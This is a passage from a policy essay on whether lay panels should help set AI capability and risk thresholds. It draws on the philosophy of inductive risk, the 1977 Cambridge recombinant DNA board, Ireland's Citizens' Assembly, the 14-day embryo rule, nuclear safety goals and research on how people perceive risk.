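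Weinberg thought that science would always be poor at predicting how particular individuals behave, and the number of attempts in the worked example depends on such behaviour. Koessler and colleagues point out that the relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might attack and with what resources. No single group of experts is well placed to fill in the whole risk model.

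Weinberg also counted value judgments as trans-science. A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. The distinction is useful for AI thresholds because no amount of data will show how much risk is worth accepting, but estimates of the number of attempts may improve as governments and companies record more incidents and near misses. A threshold based on today's estimate should therefore be open to revision.

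Weinberg wanted scientists to use their usual methods to settle questions that science can answer, and he worried that public argument might force a conclusion before the evidence was in. He also thought public discussion could make remote dangers seem more likely than they were. But he argued that when experts disagreed about a question science could not answer, scientists had no monopoly on wisdom and should welcome the public into the debate. He partly credited public participation for the stronger emphasis on safety in American reactors. Similar Soviet reactors had until recently lacked containment shells, which are meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident.

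For the trans-scientific part of a dispute, Weinberg preferred formal hearings in which opposing experts face questions before a board, partly because questioning forces them to admit where their knowledge ends. He did not propose a lay panel, but a citizens' jury is much like such a hearing, except that lay people ask the questions and reach the judgment. His argument supports giving them a say on the tolerance and on how to treat uncertainty, but not letting them vote on whether a test result is correct.

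### Value judgments inside the tests

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that experts cannot provide a neutral test result. If he is right, technical work and value judgments cannot be cleanly divided. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should, for moral reasons, demand much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

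Capability tests can miss a dangerous model or wrongly flag a safe one. Suppose evaluators compare 50 novices who have access to a model with 50 who don't, using a safe task that resembles one stage of a dangerous project. Suppose also that 10% of unaided novices succeed and that the model doubles this to 20%, the kind of uplift that mattered in the worked example. If the evaluators accept a 5% chance of flagging a model that makes no difference, they will flag this one only about 40% of the time. If they accept a 20% chance, they will flag it about 70% of the time.

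Statistical theory gives the error rates for each rule but does not determine which rule to use. If one model in ten is dangerous, the looser rule is better when missing a dangerous model is more than 4.5 times as bad as restricting a safe one. Someone who thinks a missed danger is only twice as bad should prefer the stricter rule. A bigger trial, with about 270 people in each group, could reduce both error rates to 5%. But trials cost money and take time, so evaluators usually still have to trade one error against the other. Evaluators who adopt a convention such as the 5% level are also making that choice, even if they don't think about it.

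The burden of proof works much the same way. OpenAI strengthened its precautions for Astra because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. A company that waited for proof of those capabilities could have looked at the same tests and left its precautions unchanged. Neither company would have made a factual mistake, because one would be asking whether the capabilities could be ruled out and the other whether they had been proven.

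Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended Rudner's argument from the final verdict to the earlier stages of research. Her main example is a 1978 study by Dow Chemical toxicologists of whether dioxin, a toxic pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Regulators relied on it heavily. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. The 1990 team of seven, whose review the paper industry had requested, classified the slides they disagreed on by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their reassessment.

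Pathologists examining slides from a rat study of dioxin will tend to understate its danger if they count every borderline slide as harmless, and overstate it if they count every one as cancer. Douglas argues that they should consider which error would be worse. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally prevent bias, but the pathologists could recognize slides from the two highest-dose groups by the visible liver damage.

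How scientists interpreted the results mattered even more. The study had 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect an extra cancer in one rat in 100. Scientists who saw no effect at the lowest dose could infer that the dose was safe, or that the study was too small to show the harm. Countries that assumed that a safe dose exists set limits about 100 times higher than countries such as the United States, which assumed that any dose carries some risk. This expert judgment changed the limit as much as the full range of uncertainty about attempts did in the worked example.

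Capability evaluations involve similar judgments. Graders have to decide whether a vague answer about a dangerous procedure would have helped anyone. When a model fails a task, evaluators have to decide whether it lacks the ability or would have succeeded with better instructions. They also have to judge how well success on a safe substitute predicts success at the real task. Regulators have traditionally treated experts' risk estimates as free of contested values, and left those values to the later decision about what to do. Douglas's dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making* (1998), rejects that division.

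She argues that values may influence how much evidence experts ask for, given the consequences of error, but that wanting something to be true is never evidence that it is. She also accepts that values matter little where the chance of error is tiny. Graders face no dilemma when a model completes a dangerous task on every attempt. The difficult cases are models close to a threshold, which are also the cases where a company is most likely to want outside advice.

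### Could experts report probabilities and leave the choice to others?

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgment. He concluded that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses and instead report how probable each one is, leaving other people to decide what to do. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor vaccinating children needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet vaccinating pet monkeys. A scientist who declares it safe or unsafe will fail one of them, but both can use a reported probability to make their own decision.

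This fits AI well, because one evaluation often informs several decisions. A company may use it to decide whether to run a model internally, offer it to vetted researchers, sell it to the public or publish it for anyone to download. Publication cannot be undone. A 3% chance that the model has a dangerous ability might be acceptable for release to vetted researchers but far too high for publication, so a decision-maker who is told only that the model is "below the threshold" lacks necessary information.

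Jeffrey's approach also shows where a lay judgment would fit. Suppose that missing a dangerous model is *k* times as bad as restricting a safe one, and that evaluators put the probability of danger at *p*. Restricting the model is better when *p* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). If a missed danger is 99 times as bad, the company should restrict the model at any probability above 1%. If it is nine times as bad, the cut-off is 10%. If evaluators reported 5%, the company would therefore restrict the model in the first case and release it in the second. The evaluators supply *p*, and a regulator or lay panel could supply *k* without knowing how the tests work.

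Rudner had anticipated the proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, which also requires a value judgment. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he conceded that the objection was weighty. He also admitted that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports a probability, that it would be hard to apply, and that it bears little resemblance to ordinary science, where textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without attaching a probability to them.

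A more recent defence avoids the need for exact probabilities. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) argues that scientists can avoid value-laden choices by stating their findings carefully and making the uncertainty explicit. Its example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. Experts who cannot justify a single figure can give a range, and those who cannot agree on a range can say which outcomes they cannot rule out. In the worked example, they would report only "between 2 and 200 attempts".

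Careful wording can only partly keep value judgments out of technical advice. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that advisers have to make such judgments in practice because they must communicate their results in a particular form. An evaluator whose real opinion is vague has to decide how to fit it into a category such as "High", and rounding up or down has consequences. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve, including one between saying something useful and avoiding error. An estimate of "between 2 and 200" is safer than "about 20", but the range is so wide that a company still has to choose a threshold within it.

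For a simple trial, the case for reporting probabilities is strong. Evaluators can publish both groups' success rates, the margin of error and the chance that the trial would have missed a doubling. They can count the borderline answers first as harmful and then as harmless, and show whether the choice changes the result. They can do all this without deciding how bad a mistake would be. If the pathologists in the dioxin study had reported their results this way, regulators could have seen how much depended on the doubtful slides.

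The approach works less well for a whole evaluation. Evaluators make hundreds of small decisions, such as which tasks to include and how long to spend drawing out a model's abilities, and nobody could report the result under every combination. Many of the probabilities would also be guesses. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company can exploit this uncertainty to produce the low figure it wants. They suggest that regulators could require outside assessors, or have different people estimate each stage of an attack so that no one person controls the total.

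Experts can therefore leave the largest value judgments to others, but they will still make smaller ones. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, recommends that advisers state social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and work out several policy packages that serve different goals. Evaluators might present one version of a capability threshold for people who most fear missing a danger and another for people who worry more about losing a useful model.

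The timing of the choice matters too. Koessler and colleagues note that once companies know the risk, they have strong incentives to argue that it is acceptable, and that choosing a limit in advance makes this harder. The same applies to the weight given to each kind of error. If a panel chose that weight before the tests began, neither the panel nor the company would know which answer favoured the company.

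## Have lay panels ever set a technical safety limit?

Lay people have set a technical safety limit at least once. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, followed the advice of a board of local residents and passed a law on genetic research that banned the most hazardous experiments. In 2017 an Irish citizens' assembly voted on how late in pregnancy abortion should be lawful, and parliament later enacted the 12-week limit the assembly had backed. The 14-day limit on growing human embryos for research is a weaker precedent, because a government committee proposed it and a lay panel considered it only decades later.

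### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

Recombinant DNA research involves joining genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s, when the technique was new, some biologists feared that it could produce a bacterium that spread a new disease. They put off the riskiest experiments in 1974 and met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to discuss safety. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, issued guidelines based largely on that meeting.

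The guidelines relied on physical and biological containment (Scheffler, 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). Physical containment ranged from P1, the least restrictive type of laboratory, to P4, the most restrictive. Biological containment meant working with organisms that were unlikely to spread to people. At level EK2, researchers used a weakened strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory.

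Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had long feuded with the university, called public hearings and asked scientists there to guarantee that there was no risk at all. Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), a podcast episode with recordings of the hearings, includes one councillor's complaint that "we are not scientists". The council imposed a three-month moratorium, which it later extended, and asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board.

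Sullivan approached residents "from different walks of life", including a nun, a former mayor, a structural engineer and a public health nurse. He explained his choice in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He decided against mixing supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the rest. He also decided against a panel of scientists, because the city's problem arose from scientists disagreeing and he thought it would be very hard to find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds.

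The panel's members were not chosen by lottery, and not all of them were complete outsiders. One was a doctor certified in infectious diseases. Another, Sheldon Krimsky, was a university sociologist whom Scheffler describes as aligned with Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists who criticised the research. The first chair, who was also the city's acting health commissioner, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, which left eight voting members.

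Sullivan asked the board whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in Cambridge. The board could hire consultants, examine laboratory designs and request reports from the universities' own safety committees. Over more than four months, it heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. The witnesses ranged from NIH officials to laboratory technicians. Members saw themselves as a citizens' court and wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city.

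The board unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra safeguards. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made these additions to the federal rules:

- Every institution had to write a safety manual and train all its laboratory staff.
- Its safety committee had to include several disciplines, someone from the technical staff and at least one community member from outside the institution.
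- All experiments in P3 laboratories had to use organisms with at least EK2 containment.
- Laboratories had to check the purity of the strains they used and test the resulting organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
- They had to try to detect whether organisms survived in or escaped through their workers, for example by monitoring the workers' gut bacteria.
- They had to investigate unusual illnesses among workers and report them to the city.
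- P2 and P3 premises had to be free of rodents and insects.
- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every research proposal and visit the laboratories.
- Nobody could carry out an experiment that the NIH considered too hazardous for a P3 laboratory with EK2 organisms.

A violation could bring a fine of $200 a day and the closure of the laboratory.

The board set its limit on an existing scale, and even the strictest of its additions came from elsewhere. Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that this addition, the EK2 rule, came from a University of Michigan study, which had recommended it for every level of laboratory. Daniel Hayes, who had become the board's chair, said members expected the NIH to move some experiments from P4 down to P3, and wanted "one more caution" that would cause researchers little trouble. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research,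 thought the rule strict enough for P4 experiments. He did not believe that any of the other 12 sites with NIH funding followed it.

Accounts differ on how far the board departed from expert advice. The Harvard Crimson calls its rules only slightly more stringent than the NIH's. Park and Thacher's *Dealing With Experts* (1977) calls them "significantly stricter", but they were writing in Science for the People's own magazine and had reason to play up the difference. Local biologists' reactions suggest that the rules did restrict them. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained to his provost that the city prohibited experiments the NIH allowed. The city's new health commissioner, Melvin Chalfen, acknowledged that many biologists felt severely handicapped, but was unmoved. He thought that if safe enough organisms did not exist, the rule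 gave scientists a reason to create them.

The council adopted the ordinance 9–0 on 7 February 1977, about a month after it received the report. Vellucci's amendment to ban the research entirely had already failed. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* describes how Vellucci voted for the ordinance and then filed an affidavit recording his opposition to it.

It is hard to judge the board's choice by what happened next. Experiments soon suggested that the dangers were small, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines so much that, by Distillations' account, Harvard turned its planned laboratory into offices. The EK2 rule therefore probably added little safety and burdened researchers somewhat, but nobody could have been sure of that in January 1977. The lack of a disaster doesn't vindicate the board, because there would probably have been none without it. The best contemporary evidence in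 the board's favour is that Meselson and George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, both praised its work.

The board's reasoning had two gaps that matter for AI. It reported that the universities' possible loss of funding and researchers was "never an issue" in its deliberations. Setting those losses aside protected the board from pressure, but a panel that sets a risk tolerance has to consider what society gives up. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, says the debate was almost entirely about accidental releases and left out deliberate misuse. Current AI thresholds for weapons are mostly about deliberate misuse. The city was partly responsible for this omission, because the board's instructions concerned laboratory containment and accidents.

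In 1978 the city accidentally repealed the ordinance while passing another law, and by 1979 the Biohazards Committee had too few members to function. The repeal came to light in 1980, when Biogen, a biotechnology company, asked about opening a laboratory. The council passed a revised ordinance in 1981, after negotiations with Biogen and a meeting between its president and the reconvened review board.

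The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993) no longer included the EK2 rule. Changes to the NIH guidelines now took effect in Cambridge automatically unless the health commissioner acted on them within 60 days. But the city still banned work that required the highest level of containment, by then called BL4, and still required a community representative on each institution's safety committee.

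### The Irish votes on gestational limits

Under the 1983 Eighth Amendment to Ireland's constitution, abortion was illegal unless the woman's life was at risk. In 2016 the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, asked the Citizens' Assembly to consider the amendment. Its members were 99 citizens chosen by lottery and a chair, the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy. They spent four weekends on the subject before meeting on 22 and 23 April 2017 to vote. According to the Citizens' Assembly (2017), members first agreed on the issues and wording of the ballots, so they had some control over what they were asked.

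The Journal's *Citizens' Assembly recommends abortion to be allowed without restrictions* reported that 87% voted against keeping the amendment in full. A later ballot listed possible reasons for an abortion. For each reason, members who thought abortion should be lawful could choose a limit of 12 weeks, 22 weeks or no limit, according to newDemocracy's *Citizens' Assembly abortion voting more nuanced than it first appeared* (2017). Twelve weeks is about the end of the first trimester, and 22 weeks is close to the earliest point at which a baby can survive outside the womb. Support was highest, at 93%, where there was a serious physical risk to the woman's life.

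The ballot that mattered most for the later law was on abortion without restriction as to reason. RTÉ, the national broadcaster, reported that 64% voted in favour. Of those, 48% chose a limit of 12 weeks, 44% chose 22 weeks and 8% wanted no limit.

| Abortion without restriction as to reason | Share of those in favour | Approximate share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 weeks | 48% | 31% |
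| Up to 22 weeks | 44% | 28% |
| No limit | 8% | 5% |
| Should not be lawful | | 36% |

No single limit won a majority. But a member who would allow an abortion at 20 weeks would presumably also allow one at ten, so about 64% accepted abortion on these terms up to 12 weeks and only about 33% accepted it later. Twelve weeks was therefore the highest limit on the ballot that most members could accept.

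The result also depended on the choices offered. If the ballot had included 16 weeks, the 33% who accepted a later limit would presumably have accepted that too. A 16-week limit would then have needed another 17 percentage points for a majority, or just over half of the members who chose 12 weeks, and nobody knows whether they would have agreed. A panel choosing between two or three tiers of AI capability would have the same problem, because whoever draws up the tiers decides which compromises are available.

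I-CONnect's *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly* summarises the Assembly's full recommendations as three tiers: abortion for any reason up to 12 weeks, for certain reasons up to 22 weeks, and for a few reasons with no limit. Comparing these recommendations with expert advice makes less sense than it does in Cambridge, because doctors could explain foetal development and the risks to the woman, but medicine has no correct answer to how late an abortion should be allowed.

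A parliamentary committee then spent three months on the recommendations. It voted 12 to five, with four abstentions, for abortion without restriction up to 12 weeks, and 14 to six for repeal of the amendment, according to *Committee recommends repealing the Eighth* (2017). It chose the same limit as the Assembly partly for its own reasons. In a debate in the Houses of the Oireachtas (2018), a speaker said the committee had seen how complicated it would be to legislate for pregnancies that result from rape or incest. With a limit that applied whatever the reason for the abortion, no one had to establish how a woman had become pregnant.

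The committee did not accept all of the Assembly's recommendations. Hot Press' *Citizens' Assembly delivers verdict on 8th* reported that the Assembly had supported abortion for serious foetal abnormalities that were unlikely to be fatal. The committee rejected that ground, according to the Houses of the Oireachtas' *Article 40.3.3 should be repealed simpliciter* (2017). The committee also recommended simply repealing the amendment, whereas the Assembly had voted to replace it.

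In a May 2018 referendum, 66.4% of voters chose repeal. The government had already published its plan for a 12-week limit, so voters had a good idea of what would follow. Parliament included the limit in an Act that December. The Assembly's influence on the choice of 12 weeks is hard to tell, because the committee had its own reason for choosing it and several other European countries already had similar limits. But the Assembly's vote showed politicians that a varied group of citizens, after hearing the evidence, would go much further than the existing law.

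In the same debate, the speaker also asked whether a doctor should be able to advise an abortion when the risk to the woman's life was 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, and argued that such decisions belonged to doctors and their patients. Parliament chose not to set a percentage in the 2018 Act, which relies on doctors' judgement of the risk. Irish lawmakers were willing to write a number of weeks into law, which anyone can count, but not a probability of death, because that has to be estimated. A risk threshold for AI would also be a number that someone has to estimate.

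### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The 14-day limit is older and better known than the other two, but no lay panel set it. An American government ethics board proposed it in 1979. In Britain, a committee of doctors, scientists, lawyers and others, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, proposed it in a 1984 report on fertility treatment and embryo research. Both bodies heard from the public through meetings and hundreds of letters, but their members made the decision.

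Parliament adopted the limit in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. Researchers must stop growing an embryo after 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The primitive streak is a band of cells that marks where the body will form. Until about that point an embryo can still split into twins, which Warnock's committee considered important in deciding when an individual begins to develop. The law combines a biological feature that people cared about with a day count that is easier to check.

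For decades the limit barely restricted scientists, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for that long. In 2016 two teams, one British and one American, grew embryos for almost two weeks and stopped to respect the limit. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British research body, notes that researchers now destroy embryos at 14 days because of the law rather than any technical obstacle. Many would like to study later days to learn more about early development, miscarriage and congenital disorders.

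Hopkins Van Mil's *Public dialogue on research involving early human embryos* (2023) describes workshops held in the summer of 2023, in which about 70 members of the British public discussed embryo research for some 15 hours in total. Participants were most hopeful about research that could explain miscarriage, prevent conditions such as spina bifida and make fertility treatment more successful. They worried about genetic alteration of humans and wanted strong regulation of any change to the 14-day limit, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New report shows public support for extending the 14-day rule*.

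The support for an extension deserves some caution. According to *Public dialogue on early human embryo research*, the dialogue was commissioned by the Human Developmental Biology Initiative (HDBI), a group of scientists who study early human development and could benefit from a longer limit. However, HDBI had one outside firm run the workshops and another evaluate them. Participants also had great confidence in the regulation of embryo research even though they knew little about the regulator or the law.

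In November 2024 the regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, recommended extending the 14-day limit to 28 days. It cited scientific progress, and the Progress Educational Trust reports that it also found evidence of support for an extension. Thompson says in *HFEA chief executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo* that the Authority weighed the views of people who oppose all embryo research, and of others who would first like more research on the days up to 14. The public dialogue therefore contributed to the case for changing the limit, but the regulator chose the 28-day figure.

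Only parliament can change the Act, and in June 2026 the limit was still 14 days. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Reviewing the 14-day rule for human embryo research* describes a four-phase review meant to inform new legislation. *If it's time to revisit the 14-day rule* explains that the Council is running another public dialogue, on specific options for changing the limit, because the first one pointed to a need for more discussion.

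### What carries over to AI

In all three cases, people could observe whether someone had reached the limit. For an AI capability they have to infer it.

| Limit | Who devised the scale | How to check it | What has happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3 laboratory with EK2 organisms | NIH | Inspect the laboratory and the strain | City dropped the EK2 rule by 1993 but kept a ban on the top level |
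| 12 weeks of pregnancy | Doctors | Dates and ultrasound | In force since January 2019 |
| 14 days or primitive streak | Embryologists | Count the days and use a microscope | Unchanged since 1990 |
| AI capability threshold | Mostly the company concerned | Infer it from tests | Anthropic clarified or revised its thresholds in April, May and July 2026 |

The Irish Act counts weeks of pregnancy from the first day of the woman's last period, about two weeks before conception. Clinics that use this convention will date the same pregnancy to within a few days of each other, and no later discovery will show that a pregnancy dated at 12 weeks was really at 20. By contrast, an AI model that seemed to be below a threshold in spring may turn out to be above it by autumn, even though nobody has changed the model, because testers have become better at drawing out its abilities. If a panel wrote a particular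 test score into a threshold, the limit would soon be obsolete.

Cambridge is a closer match than the table suggests. Anyone could see whether a laboratory met the P3 standard, but the NIH decided which experiments needed one, and it revised those decisions as evidence came in. The 1977 ordinance required the city's committee to approve any experiment that the NIH had moved to a lower level since June 1976. The 1993 version accepted the NIH's changes by default. An AI threshold could use either rule when a company or regulator replaces a test. Requiring approval helps keep the threshold from being loosened unnoticed, but it depends on a committee that keeps meeting, and the one in Cambridge stopped within about two years. Accepting changes by default takes much less attention but returns most of the control to the experts.

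Lay people could also decide which precautions to require. Most of the board's additions were requirements for laboratories, such as training staff or reporting illnesses, and an inspector could check them without knowing how dangerous the organisms were. A panel on AI could similarly decide that once a model might have a certain ability, the company must give outside evaluators access, monitor how its own staff use the model, or report incidents. However, checking that a company has a safeguard is easier than checking that it works, and some AI safeguards are as hard to test as the model itself.

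The board's standard of proof transfers well to AI because it does not depend on what is being measured. "Beyond all reasonable doubt" serves the same purpose as the weight *k* in Jeffrey's approach. If it meant being 95% sure the research was safe, *k* was 19. The members never gave a number, and evaluators would need one, or at least an example of how much doubt was too much. But the phrase let the board make the judgement without statistics.

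People objected to the Cambridge limit, as they do to limits on AI, because the work could go elsewhere. Barbara Ackermann, a councillor who steered the board's proposals through the council, said that if scientists could not work in their laboratories they would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. Some did leave. Scheffler describes how the Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, a founder of Biogen, took important experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory to avoid delay. But Biogen later chose Cambridge over towns without rules, partly because the argument there was over and the company knew what to expect. Its scientists also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and AI companies may not have such ties to any one city.

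The 14-day limit shows the advantage of choosing a limit before anyone can reach it. *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule*, a commentary in the *Hastings Center Report*, credits the limit's success to its clarity, its stability and the public trust it has fostered. It probably also helped that no scientist had to give up a feasible experiment for 32 years after Warnock's report. OpenAI, by contrast, had to apply its definition of Critical cyber capabilities within 16 months of writing it. A panel on AI could still set limits before models reach them, but it would need to choose abilities well beyond those of current models and meet again in much less than a generation.

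## Can lay people say how much risk is acceptable?

Lay people can give regulators a usable judgment about acceptable risk if the question states what they would gain and lets them compare small probabilities with familiar ones. In 2015 American regulators considered such a judgment when they approved a medical device. Without that help, people may respond similarly to chances of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. Most polls on AI are about the pace of development, so they provide very little information about how much risk people would accept.

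### How other industries chose their limits

In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and found that government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable and companies have to show that they meet that level. The two best-documented nuclear cases suggest that the public mostly gets to comment on limits that officials have already drafted.

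Britain's two nuclear limits, yearly risks of death of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, go back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that the safety regulator publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). According to Hansard (1988), the record of parliamentary debates, a minister described it as a contribution to public discussion. People had three months to comment, and Hansard records that 24 organisations and individuals did.

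The regulator revised the document in 1992. The Independent's *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'* reported that the regulator asked existing stations to keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 and new ones below 1 in 100,000, using the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident as a comparison. The Health and Safety Executive later published another document for discussion, then based its framework for all the industries it regulates on the same method. Twenty-four outsiders had commented on the limit that became the model for this framework.

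The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission consulted more widely. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, it held workshops for people from a range of disciplines, then published draft safety goals in 1982 and discussed them at public meetings. It adopted the goals on a trial basis in 1983 and in final form in 1986. Under the final goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people near a plant already face, and the plant should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying from cancer. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal allowed an added risk of about 5 in 10 million a year.

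Engineers need a more specific limit to design to. Behrens and Özcan report that American operators must keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year, and that the French limit is ten times stricter. Working out how core damage leads to deaths takes a risk model, but a resident who knows nothing about reactors can have an opinion on whether 0.1% is a fair addition to the risks of ordinary life. The Commission heard from such people and then chose the 0.1% figure itself.

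### What people's behaviour reveals

The comparison with traffic accidents relies on an idea that the engineer Chauncey Starr set out in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). Starr assumed that society had learned by trial and error to balance the risks and benefits of established technologies. If so, accident statistics would show what risks people accept, and nobody would need to ask them. He estimated the deaths per hour of exposure to activities such as driving, flying and hunting, and compared these rates with the activities' monetary benefits.

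Starr concluded that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them, such as living near a power plant. He also found that acceptable risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would tolerate about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. An AI system that anyone can use would fall under the stricter standard for imposed risks if its misuse could kill people who never used it.

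A serious weakness of Starr's method is that people may take a risk without finding it acceptable. They may drive on a dangerous road because they don't know the danger or have no other way to get to work. A new technology also has no accident record. Schuett and colleagues found that AI experts were neutral (−0.02 on a scale from −2 to 2) about basing risk thresholds on the risks people seem to accept in everyday life. They were more favourable to using expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). The low score concerns Starr's method, so it is weak evidence of what experts think about asking people directly.

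In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations, smoking and nuclear power. Participants then said whether the present risk of each was acceptable and, if it wasn't, how many times safer the activity would have to become.

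Participants thought most of the risks were too high, which is evidence against Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance. The risks they perceived had little relation to the benefits, but the level of risk they would accept was higher for more beneficial activities. Participants were therefore weighing risks against benefits, as Starr thought people did, but were dissatisfied with the balance society had struck.

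Participants also rated each risk on nine characteristics, including whether people took it voluntarily, whether they could control it, how new it was, how well science understood it, and whether it inspired dread. These ratings helped predict how much risk participants would accept for a given benefit. They rated nuclear power poorly on almost every characteristic. In follow-up work, participants expected nuclear power to kill very few people in an ordinary year but still rated it among the greatest risks, largely because they thought an accident could be catastrophic.

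A sample of 76 people from one organisation cannot represent the public, although later studies with other groups found similar patterns. If those patterns apply to AI, people will probably want a stricter limit on frontier AI than on a familiar technology with the same expected number of deaths, because frontier AI is new, poorly understood, hard for an individual to control and possibly catastrophic.

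Some of this extra caution is reasonable. Dutch nuclear regulators also give large disasters extra weight, and many people would say a company should meet a higher standard when it endangers others without their consent. Unfamiliarity is a weaker reason, since it may fade as people learn more. If a lay panel asked for a very strict limit, it would help regulators to know which of these reasons the panel relied on.

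### Why very small numbers are difficult

People's answers also depend on how a probability is expressed. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked mental health clinicians whether to discharge a patient. When told that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing a violent act, 21% of the clinicians refused. When told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit one, 41% refused. The two statements mean the same thing, but the second probably makes it easier to picture violent people.

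A larger number can make a smaller risk look worse. In Yamagishi's *When a 12.86% Mortality Is More Dangerous than 24.14%* (1997), participants judged a disease that kills 1,286 people out of 10,000 to be more dangerous than one that kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second is almost twice as deadly.

The risks in AI thresholds are often much smaller than these, and people are particularly bad at telling very small risks apart. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, described a chemical plant whose yearly chance of a deadly accident was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. Participants who saw only one figure judged the plant about equally safe whichever figure they saw. They became more sensitive to the difference when they also got detailed descriptions of other risks along the same scale.

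Strong emotion makes the problem worse. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked students how much they would pay to avoid a 1% or a 99% chance of a bad outcome. When the outcome was losing $20, the typical student would pay $1 to avoid the 1% chance and $18 to avoid the 99% chance. For a painful electric shock, the figures were $7 and $10. The students seemed to react to the thought of the shock and largely ignore its probability. A panel that has just heard a vivid account of an engineered pandemic could do the same.

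Better presentation can help people value small risks more consistently. In *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction* (2001), Corso, Hammitt and Graham asked Americans what they would pay for a safer car. People should be willing to pay about twice as much for twice the reduction in a small risk. Respondents given only the numbers did not come close to this, but those who also saw the risk as dots on a page or on a logarithmic scale, where each step is ten times the last, came much closer.

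These findings weaken the case for asking a panel a single question such as "Would you accept 1 in 100,000?" They are less of a problem if the panel instead places AI on a ladder of familiar risks, because it only needs to choose the right rung, and a capability threshold can't use much more precision than that.

Specialists can also mislead the public without meaning to. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that an AI researcher who gives a 10% chance of doom may be expressing great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor. A panel comparing the researcher's number with an airline's accident rate should know that the accident rate is a frequency calculated from millions of flights and the researcher's number is a degree of belief, although a danger isn't acceptable just because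 nobody can measure it.

### Patients and weight-loss devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has shown that a survey can give regulators a usable risk limit. *Incorporating Patient-Preference Evidence into Regulatory Decision Making* (Ho et al., 2015) reports the agency's survey of 540 American adults with obesity. Participants repeatedly chose between hypothetical weight-loss devices that differed in the amount of weight lost, the duration of the effect, the side effects and the risk of death.

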